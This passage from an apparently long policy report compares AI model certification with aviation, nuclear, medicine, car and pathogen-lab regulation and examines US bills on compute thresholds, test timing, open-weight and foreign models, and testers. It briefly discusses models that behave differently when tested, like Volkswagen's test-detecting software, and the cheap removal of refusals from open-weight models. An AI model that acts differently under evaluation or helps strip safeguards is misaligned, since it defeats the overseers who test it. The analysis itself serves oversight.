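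| Production certificate | Approval of how a company secures and deploys its models | The company can copy a model exactly, so manufacturing defects hardly matter |
| Airworthiness certificate | None | Each copy of a model is identical |
| Grounding | Shutting off access to a model | Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model |

In July 2026, Boeing regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates, the one step with no AI equivalent. That power does not cover approving new designs. The FAA's decision is therefore weak evidence for letting AI companies approve their own models, or for thinking that regulators have forgotten the crashes.

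Aircraft are also much easier to certify than AI models. Engineers know how much force a wing can take and can estimate how often a part will fail. Nobody can yet show that a model has less than a one-in-a-billion chance per conversation of helping someone make a pathogen. An AI regulator would have to work out its criteria while the applicant waits, much as the FAA does with air taxis. The FAA can take years to do this, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving the previous version.

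Aviation regulators can also learn from a long record of accidents. Investigators recover the wreckage, work out what failed and recommend changes to the rules. There is no known biological or nuclear disaster involving AI, so testers cannot check whether their tests would have predicted one.

Airliners also have a narrow job, carrying people between airports within known limits of speed and weight. A general-purpose model may help one user with a poem and the next with a laboratory experiment. The MCAS case suggests that this range of uses makes testing much harder. Boeing misjudged how trained pilots would react to one fault in one kind of aircraft, while an AI tester has to make assumptions about millions of people with very different skills and intentions.

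The greatest difference is that some of those people will be trying to cause harm. Aircraft certification mostly assumes that pilots want to land safely and leaves hijackers largely to the security services, so it can treat failures as matters of chance. Suppose an AI safeguard fails on one dangerous request in 10,000. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer. A failure rate acceptable for accidental faults may therefore be far too high when someone is looking for the fault.

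Despite these differences, some parts of the aviation system would work for AI, including a separate authority with the legal power to refuse approval and the duty to disclose, which Congress strengthened after the crashes. An AI law modelled on this duty would require developers to hand over unfavourable test results, even ones they think are unrepresentative, as Boeing presumably thought the ten-second test was. It would also require them to report changes made after an evaluation. A developer that weakened a filter or gave a model new tools after the government tested it would repeat Boeing's mistake of redesigning MCAS without analysing it again.

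An AI law could also copy the 2020 limit on delegation. Before letting a company's staff do some of the testing, the authority would have to decide for itself which capabilities were new or dangerous. It would need enough experts to do that, and the FAA's 24 engineers were too few even in an industry with decades of experience.

A regulator's power to ground aircraft could also be applied to AI models that run on a company's servers. The five months between the two 737 MAX crashes suggest that the law should define what evidence is enough to use that power. Otherwise officials may wait for a second disaster before they act. For open-weight models, an authority would have to rely much more on the decision whether to allow release.

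Supporters of mandatory testing can fairly argue that commercial incentives did not make Boeing careful enough. The crashes cost it tens of billions of dollars, far more than simulator training would have, and its managers still took the risk. Supporters can also cite information that Boeing employees knew but did not pass on. But they cannot fairly call the MAX purely self-certified, or assume that requiring government certification would have stopped it, because the FAA certified it.

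Boeing's representatives worked to federal standards, and the FAA could take their powers away, as it did in 2019 and 2022. Aviation built its good safety record under this oversight, so the record does not show that companies can be left to police themselves. No federal agency could take such powers away from an AI company today. Defenders of self-certification can still fairly say that the manufacturer knows its product best. They can also say that a regulator without that knowledge may give the public false confidence, since the MAX with the missing bolts had passed a government inspection.

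## What nuclear power, medicines, cars and pathogen laboratories add

The FAA can refuse to approve an aircraft but leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer. Regulators of nuclear plants, medicines, cars and dangerous pathogens divide the work differently. A comparison should cover who writes the standard, who runs the tests, who decides, and who bears the burden of proof. The AI debate tends to neglect the burden of proof, which determines what happens when tests are inconclusive, as tests for biological uplift often are.

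### Nuclear power: staged licences and resident inspectors

A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the two older routes, in which the company either gets a construction permit first and an operating licence later or applies for both together. Either way, the company analyses its own design and must convince the NRC that the design is safe, so unresolved doubts count against the company.

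TerraPower, which is building a new type of reactor in Wyoming, took the two-step route. It began talks with the NRC in 2022 and applied for a construction permit in March 2024. The NRC scheduled 27 months for the review and finished it in 18, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. TerraPower still needs an operating licence, and the plant probably won't produce electricity before 2031, according to C3 News Magazine.

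The NRC also monitors nuclear plants after licensing them. Since the late 1970s it has stationed its own inspectors at the plants, at least two at each, who visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks and watch the staff work. They are the closest existing model for the independent monitors that Senator Schiff wants inside AI companies. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC employee told CNN. The employee may have wanted to defend inspections, which the agency was planning to cut, but the claim is plausible because someone who is there every day can notice things that a company would leave out of a report.

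The NRC approved those cuts in March 2026. They will reduce routine inspection hours by about 38%, which the agency justifies by the industry's consistently strong performance (NRC, 2026). Every plant keeps its two resident inspectors. By 2028 plant operators will take over from the NRC in leading the drills that test a plant's defences against attackers, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Even a strict licensing regime can therefore move partway back towards self-testing while still requiring a licence.

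Critics blame licensing for making nuclear power slow and expensive. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, points out that only two reactors came into operation in nearly 40 years under the earlier process. Those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are weaker evidence than they seem, because the NRC took about four years to license them and the builders then took more than eleven years to finish, at over twice the expected cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American nuclear construction and found that safety rules and falling productivity on building sites each explained part of the rise in costs. A new licensing route that the NRC approved in 2026 may show how much of the delay was avoidable. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half, Nuclear Engineering International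 reports.

For TerraPower, 18 months is only about a sixth of the time between the first talks and the earliest likely date for generating electricity. It would be far too long for an AI model that its developer may replace within weeks. An AI regulator could more easily copy the resident inspectors, who can follow a product during development, leaving less to review at the end.

### Medicines: company trials, government decision

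Drug companies test their own products, as AI developers do, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what they must show and whether they have shown it. A company sends the FDA its plan for testing a drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. It then runs trials, usually in three phases, starting with a few dozen volunteers and often ending with thousands of patients. The FDA can inspect the trial sites, and its statisticians reanalyse the patients' data. The company may not sell the drug until the agency agrees that it is safe and effective for its stated use.

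Access to all the results makes a large difference. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or doubtful. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative or doubtful. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only about half of all the trials positive. A law that left AI testing to developers could avoid the same distortion by making them register each safety test in advance, so that officials would know if a result was missing.

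New drugs in the United States once received deemed clearance. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but let them sell it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. If she had missed a deadline, Merrell could have started selling the drug. By the time the company gave up, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States escaped most of the harm largely because Kelsey resisted pressure from Merrell.

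In 1962 Congress changed the law to make companies wait for the FDA's approval and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. The FDA then applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938, whose makers had not had to prove that they worked. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, many of which had been on sale for decades.

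The stricter rule also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before 1962 to about 16 afterwards, and concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from better evidence. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that new drugs had also declined in other countries. Some of the missing drugs presumably wouldn't have worked.

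Evidence on speed is better, because Congress changed the speed of review without changing the standard of proof. In the 1980s reviews commonly took more than two years. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. It currently aims to review most entirely new drugs within ten months, or six for drugs that promise a major improvement, after a 60-day check that the application is complete. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They calculated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

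Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data behind this result. Both studies may well be right, since a regulator can be too slow on average and still make worse decisions in a hurry. Together they support giving an AI testing agency more staff before giving it a shorter deadline.

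How much proof to demand should also depend on what is at stake. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which error rates would serve patients best. The usual trial accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, they thought about 24% to 28% would be better. Patients who take a risky cancer drug might be saved by it, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had no say in the risk. The same reasoning therefore suggests asking for more proof where a model might help cause mass casualties, and less for its everyday faults.

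### Cars: self-certification against a federal standard

American car makers certify their own vehicles. *49 USC 30115* requires a manufacturer to certify on delivery that a car meets federal safety standards, and forbids it to do so if reasonable care would have given it reason to know that the certificate was false. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, buys and tests a sample of new cars each year, and can order recalls and fine companies. Cars are on sale while NHTSA tests them, so the government has to show that something is wrong with them.

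The manufacturer can also choose its evidence. NHTSA (2020) holds that the official test procedures apply only to the agency's own tests, and that a manufacturer need not design a car so that it can be tested this way. This leaves room for unusual vehicles, but a similar rule would be a serious mistake for AI, because a company could certify a model that no outsider could check.

Recalls work well only if companies report defects promptly. Some General Motors employees had known for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could turn off a car's engine and disable its airbags, but the company did not recall the cars until 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

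The European Union requires a national authority to approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold, after tests that an authorised technical service carries out or supervises. Road deaths are much rarer in the EU than in the United States, at between four and five per 100,000 people in 2023 compared with about 12. These figures are nearly useless for comparing the two systems of certification, because Americans also drive further, often in larger vehicles.

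Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2015) made a closer comparison, funded by an association of car makers. They found that cars built to European rules protected people better in frontal and side crashes, and cars built to American rules did better in rollovers. These results probably reflect the requirements in each set of standards more than who certifies the cars. There is no good evidence that prior approval makes cars safer in a crash than self-certification against a binding standard does, which counts in favour of self-certification.

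It also means that much depends on the standard. Covington (2026) reports that in January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve a purpose. If the agency dropped a standard that was still useful, car makers could sell less safe cars while still certifying honestly.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

American law regulates car emissions more strictly than crash safety. Makers must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their cars will meet the emission standards (EPA, 2015), and they cannot sell a car until the agency has issued a certificate. The EPA relied mostly on the makers' test results and repeated some of the tests itself. Volkswagen got cars through this system for about seven years by programming them to detect when they were being tested.

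In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. When it detected a test, it turned the emission controls fully on, and on the road it made them much less effective. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States. Those with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and those with the larger engine up to nine times. The Congressional Research Service puts the worldwide total at a reported 11 million vehicles. Many had also passed Europe's approval process.

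The software behaved the same whoever was testing, so repeating the official test would not have exposed the fraud. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators found the fraud after an independent analysis. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on the road. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The engineers had expected to show that diesel cars could be clean and weren't looking for fraud.

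After outsiders published the results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that failed to solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, once the EPA and California's regulator had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Outsiders had discovered the problem, but the company admitted the deception because regulators had the power to refuse approval.

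A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests to look for such software, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports. It did not tell them what the tests would be. The European Union began requiring emission tests on the road in 2017, and a 2018 law gave the European Commission power to check cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over the smaller engine alone, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*, and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The prospect of penalties on this scale had not deterred the company, presumably because the people responsible did not expect to be caught.

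An AI model may start behaving differently under test even if nobody programmed it to, but surprise tests and checks during ordinary use would help against that too.

### Pathogen laboratories: control of people and materials

The existing control closest to the biological danger from AI is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. It covers listed pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Before a laboratory gets a certificate to work with any of them, it must apply, let inspectors visit and meet all the rules. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access, and must repeat the check every three years. The program reports that 230 organisations and 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024, and that it carried out 196 inspections that year.

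Each approval covers specified work in specified rooms. A laboratory that wants to add a pathogen or change an experiment has to apply for an amendment. The program approved 960 amendments in 2024, and more than half were changes to work it had already authorised. An AI law could likewise require developers to get permission to change a system after its evaluation, instead of only reporting the change.

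Laboratories must also report every loss, theft or release immediately. In 2024 they reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, a term that includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory. None of the releases made anyone ill. The program says that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public is known to have fallen ill because of work in regulated laboratories. Serious accidents are rare anyway, so this record is weaker evidence of the system's success than it seems. The 273 reports may be better evidence, because they show that officials hear about small failures, whereas Anthropic was slow even to notice the false police tip.

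The background checks are fairly coarse. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, most often because they were in the country unlawfully. A records check cannot reveal the intentions of someone with a clean record. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately. Checks on the users of a powerful biological model would have the same weakness, though they would still keep out many unvetted people.

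Independence was a problem here too. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the two departments were overseeing some of their own laboratories. Each department now inspects the other's laboratories, and GAO considers all 11 of its recommendations carried out. In Britain, a separate health and safety agency oversees such laboratories. A department that builds or buys AI models would have a similar conflict of interest if it also had to certify them.

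The program's largest gap is that it covers only the agents and toxins on its list. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) counts 68 of them, and notes that no other overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. A new pathogen designed with an AI model might not be on the list. The program also does not license knowledge, so a model that explains how to grow a listed pathogen needs no registration.

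A federal policy of July 2026 tries to close part of this gap. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that it replaces earlier frameworks, which relied on a limited list of pathogens, with one that considers what the research might lead to. The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), requires scientists who want federal money to state in writing whether their work could make a biological agent more dangerous. If it might, an independent body reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days. The same body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no such risk. If it audited a full quarter at random, a scientist who made four false statements would have about a 68% chance of being audited at least once.

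This is self-certification with random checks, and penalties can include losing federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it, and it does not generally prohibit research done purely on computers, even when that research designs new biological agents. If an AI company used its own money to test whether its model could design a dangerous virus, the policy would not require it to tell anyone, as long as nobody tried to make the virus.

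### When self-certification has been acceptable

| Regime | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who decides | Who must prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | NRC | The company, with NRC inspectors on site | NRC | The company |
| Medicines | FDA | The company; the FDA reanalyses the data | FDA | The company |
| Car safety, United States | NHTSA | The manufacturer; NHTSA tests a sample | The manufacturer | The government |
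| Car safety, Europe | The EU and UN bodies | A technical service, or the manufacturer under its supervision | A national authority | The manufacturer |
| Car emissions, United States | EPA and California | The manufacturer; regulators repeat some tests | EPA | The manufacturer |
| Listed pathogens | The health and agriculture departments | Government inspectors | The same departments | The laboratory |
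| Frontier AI models, United States | Mostly the developer | The developer; CAISI by agreement | The developer | Whoever objects to the release |

Of the established regimes in the table, only American car safety lets the company certify its own product. That is tolerable because someone other than the company has written a clear standard, failures are visible and limited in size, and the company can recall the product. Nuclear plants, medicines, car emissions and pathogen laboratories each fail at least one of these three conditions. Drivers cannot see nitrogen oxides, a patient may not be able to tell a drug's side effects from the disease, and a reactor accident or an escaped virus could do enormous damage before anyone could stop it. Politics and past disasters also shaped these laws. The three conditions are reasons to allow self-certification, but a legislature may still require approval,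 as Europe does for cars even though all three hold.

Frontier models do not yet meet the first condition, because developers write most of the standards themselves. Congress could change that. It would be fairly easy to set a standard for protecting model weights from theft, or for how often a model must refuse dangerous requests. Defining an acceptable amount of biological uplift would be much harder, so the standard for the most serious risks might remain vague for years.

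The second condition holds for many everyday faults but not for help with a weapon, where the first sign of failure could be an attack. The ignition-switch deaths at General Motors came one crash at a time, so the early ones could have been a warning, but an epidemic might not give one.

Recall is the condition that depends most on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair or withdraw it for everyone at once, whereas many owners of recalled cars never bring them in for repair. But after a withdrawal, users would still have any instructions the model had given them, and anyone who had stolen its weights would still have a copy.

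A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. Publication lets independent researchers study the model, so they may find dangerous abilities sooner, but they can only warn people about the copies already in circulation. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for an open-weight model that might enable catastrophic misuse. For a less capable one, the second condition may still hold, and self-certification against a public standard could be enough.

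## Deciding which models must be tested, and when

If Congress wants mandatory tests for the most dangerous AI models and self-certification for the rest, it has to tell developers which rule applies before anyone knows how dangerous their models are. Drafters have used four measures: the amount of computation used in training, the cost of that computation, the developer's revenue, and the model's capabilities.

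Three federal bills combine these measures differently. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor California's SB 53 requires outside testing of models, but a testing law could borrow their definitions.

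| Text | Which models | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any developer, but most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The same | Compliance audits: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Assessments of risk: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
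| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems whose computation would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices | Commercial operators that offer the system as an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Models, or combinations of models, that are or could be made very good at seriously dangerous tasks | Any provider |

The FRONTIER Act's definitions may change. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

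### Compute, cost and revenue

A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and an official can check the figure against chip hours and electricity bills. General-purpose models trained with more computation have also usually been more capable. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations has become something of a convention. A Utah bill also used it, but failed in the state senate after the White House called the bill "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

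Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eighth as many in two years. The FRONTIER Act requires a Commerce Department official to review the threshold at least every two years, taking gains in efficiency into account, but allows the official only to raise it. This protects small companies from a law that gradually expands to cover them. But a developer could eventually build today's most dangerous models without reaching the threshold, and only Congress could then lower it. A better draft would let the official move the threshold either way.

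A cost threshold has a similar problem. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. Then $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Kill Switch Act would reach somewhat smaller models than SB 53. If the price of computation halves, $100 million buys about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the Kill Switch Act would miss some models that SB 53 covers. But the bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year, and lists biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities among the factors to consider.

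Revenue thresholds exempt start-ups and universities. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But revenue is a much better measure of whether a company can handle the paperwork than of how dangerous its models are. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a model would not be audited until its revenue was high enough.

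Another gap in the Kill Switch Act comes from its requirement that an operator have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) takes this to mean revenue from the system itself. On that reading, the law would not cover a new model in its first calendar year, whoever made it. The department could probably close the gap when it updated the definitions.

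### Capability, and the problem of testing first

Warner's bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It could therefore reach a small specialised model. It could also reach several ordinary models that are dangerous only when they work together, which a threshold based on training operations would miss.

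A developer has to test its model to learn whether it must submit the model for testing. A company that avoids looking for dangerous abilities could truthfully say it knew of none. The Secure A.I. Development Act would have a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST decide which capabilities count. The board would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting, but NIST would have to open a registry of covered models within 90 days, so the first companies might have to decide whether to register before the board had defined those capabilities. They could also contest the need to register, which is fair to them but invites a dispute over every borderline model.

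A screening test would solve part of this. The law could set a low threshold that is easy to check, such as a modest amount of computation, and require a short automated test of every model above it. Only models that scored high would go on to a full evaluation.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Say 200 models a year pass the low threshold and 10 of them are dangerous. A screening test costs $20,000 per model and a full evaluation $2 million. The screen flags 95% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of the others:

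- Fully evaluating all 200 models would cost $400 million.
- Screening them costs $4 million and flags about 28 or 29 models, whose full evaluations cost $57 million. The total is $61 million, and the screen misses one dangerous model every two years on average.
- With a lower bar, the screen might flag 99% of the dangerous models and 30% of the others. The total rises to about $138 million, and the screen misses one dangerous model every ten years.

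For pandemic risk, the extra $77 million a year looks cheap. For ordinary cybercrime, it may not be.

If developers ran the screen themselves, it would be another form of self-certification, though the authority could repeat it on a random sample. A screen also finds only the abilities its designers thought to look for. The authority would therefore need the power, as the European Commission has, to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

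### Three invented models

Imagine three models, with computation priced as above.

The first is a very large general model. Its developer used 10²⁷ operations, worth about $1.7 billion, and sells access to the model online. The developer earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI over three years.

The second is a biology model that a start-up with $10 million in revenue trained on DNA and protein sequences. Training took 10²⁴ operations, or about $1.7 million worth of computing. The protein model ESM3 took about as much computation in 2024. The start-up's model cannot hold a conversation, but a specialist could use it to design altered viral proteins.

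The third is a modified copy. A foreign laboratory trained the original with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and published the weights. A five-person American firm spent $3,500 on computation to remove the model's refusals, then published the result.

| Definition | Very large general model | Biology model | Modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered, with full duties | Escapes | Unclear; escapes the main duties |
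| FRONTIER Act | Covered, in the top tier | Escapes | Unclear; escapes the audit and the risk assessment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered, though perhaps not in its first year | Escapes | Escapes |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Covered if dangerous | Covered if dangerous | Covered if dangerous |

The biology model falls outside SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act for two reasons. Its developer used a hundredth of the threshold compute, and both texts cover only "foundation models", which the FRONTIER Act defines as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. To cover the model, Congress would have to change that definition as well as lower the compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, well below its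 general threshold of 10²⁶. The hypothetical model used ten times the biological threshold. Universities build many such models, so a rule like this would burden researchers who have little money for compliance, which is another reason to start with a cheap screen.

The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about how to count the computation behind a modified copy. It includes the computation for "the original training run" and for any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53 uses almost the same words. If the original run counts no matter who paid for it, the five-person firm has made a frontier model for $3,500. If only the firm's own computation counts, the total is a fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

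Both readings cause problems because modified copies are common. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most are presumably harmless, and no agency could evaluate them all. But some modified copies are major products. According to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026), the American company Anysphere said its coding model Composer 2 performed comparably to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model.

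A sensible rule would be to test the original model once, on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards. A developer that later modified the model would need a test only if it added substantial training in a dangerous field, or if it offered the model commercially and nobody had tested the original.

Warner's bill does best in this example, but only in theory, because all its answers depend on the words "if dangerous" and the five-person firm may never have heard of the registry.

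### When to test

An authority can't test a model before it is trained, but advance notice lets the authority prepare its testers and check the company's security, since a thief could copy the weights before the company releases the model. The EU already requires such notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model, so the authority could start asking questions then.

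Testing before internal use matters because companies now use models internally for months before releasing them to the public. A test required only at general availability could have come four months after Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models. The breach of Hugging Face also involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

The bills treat internal use of models unevenly. The 21 days in Warner's bill count back from a model's introduction into commerce, which probably excludes purely internal use. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, so Broadband Breakfast asks whether the Act would apply to an incident like Hugging Face's. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, but would leave the decision to them.

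Requiring full tests this early would slow development considerably, because developers change a model constantly during training and would have to wait weeks for approval of each version. Testing also carries risk because it requires running the model, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. But the risks arise at different times. A company's own staff are unlikely to ask a model for help with a biological weapon, so most of the weapons testing can wait until just before outsiders get access. A model can do harm by hacking or taking unauthorised actions as soon as it can run programs and reach a network. A short test of those abilities, and of the company's containment, should come before staff let the model act on the company's own systems or the internet.

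Public release is the natural time for the full evaluation, but drafters need to define release carefully. The FRONTIER Act treats a model as deployed when a third party can use, modify or copy it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Outside testers need that exception, but a company might also try to claim it for a "preview" with 10,000 customers, so the law should limit how many people can have access before the evaluation is finished.

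A model can also become more dangerous after it has passed. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as publishing its weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is circular again, because the developer must judge the risk to learn whether it has to assess the risk. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to regulations due within 180 days. A fixed list would be easier to apply:

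- further training that uses more than a set share of the original computation, or any further training on data about pathogens or weapons;
- new tools, such as control of laboratory equipment;
- a weaker filter, or access for a group of users whom the company had previously excluded;
- publication of the weights.

A yearly retest would make sense too, even for an unchanged model. Users discover better ways of prompting a model and combining it with other software, so it may become more capable in practice while its weights stay the same. For small updates, the screening test would usually be enough. Otherwise a developer that releases a new version every few weeks would have to repeat the full evaluation each time, or put off repairs to avoid it.

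### Open-weight and foreign models

For an open-weight model, the full test has to come before the developer publishes the weights, and testers should give no credit for safeguards that users can remove. A joint report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese company, costs a few thousand dollars in computation.

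The same report, published on 20 November, warns that this model is very good at hacking. In September, an American developer had found that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers have a commercial interest in such warnings, but NIST also ranked the Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far.

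American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes three companies that the committees examined. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, Anysphere built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, and DoorDash has approved and deployed several Chinese model families. The two Republican chairmen who wrote the report are mainly worried about dependence on China. They compare the models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace.

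For a testing law, the most important finding is that much of this use is hard to trace. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy without knowing the model's origin. Requiring companies to disclose the original model would be an easy first step. Without that disclosure, an authority could not tell which products to examine when the original did badly in a test.

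Testing the foreign models is fairly easy because anyone, including CAISI, can download them. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, CNAS (2026) reports. Acting on such a result is harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, said that banning models that are freely available online could violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. He preferred to discourage government contractors from using Chinese models and to publish what officials learn about their risks. The House report goes further and recommends prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Lieu's bill avoids the problem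 for now because, as written, it would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Congress can regulate American developers, foreign companies that sell access to their models in the United States, and American companies that host someone else's model. Regulating the hosts may be the most useful. Airbnb, for example, said it ran its Chinese models only through approved service providers based in the United States. A law barring such providers from offering untested powerful models would cover many ordinary business users without regulating each one.

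An American testing law would not reach a lab in Beijing that trains a model and publishes the weights, or a criminal who runs a copy on rented machines abroad. It would not have stopped the hackers who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, reportedly using a Chinese-made tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Even so, holding back a dangerous American model can give defenders more time. The two House committees believe much of China's apparent progress comes from training on the outputs of American models. If so, keeping a model off the market also makes it harder to copy. In hacking, the gap between Mythos Preview and the Zhipu model was about five months, long enough for many companies to repair the flaws Mythos had found. Five months would help much less against a new pathogen, because even the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication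 of the virus's genome to authorisation.

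## Choosing who tests and what access they get

A law that requires tests also has to name a tester. The main American candidates are CAISI, the NSA, the Energy Department with its weapons laboratories, licensed private verifiers, and the developer's own staff under government supervision. Each lacks something important:

| Tester | Power over developers today | Clearances and expertise | Money | Main conflict of interest |
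|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None; companies sign agreements | Strong on testing AI; borrows weapons experts | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Its department promotes American business |
| NSA | Can label a model "covered" but cannot demand access | Cleared staff; strongest on cyber | Classified | Wants to use the models itself |
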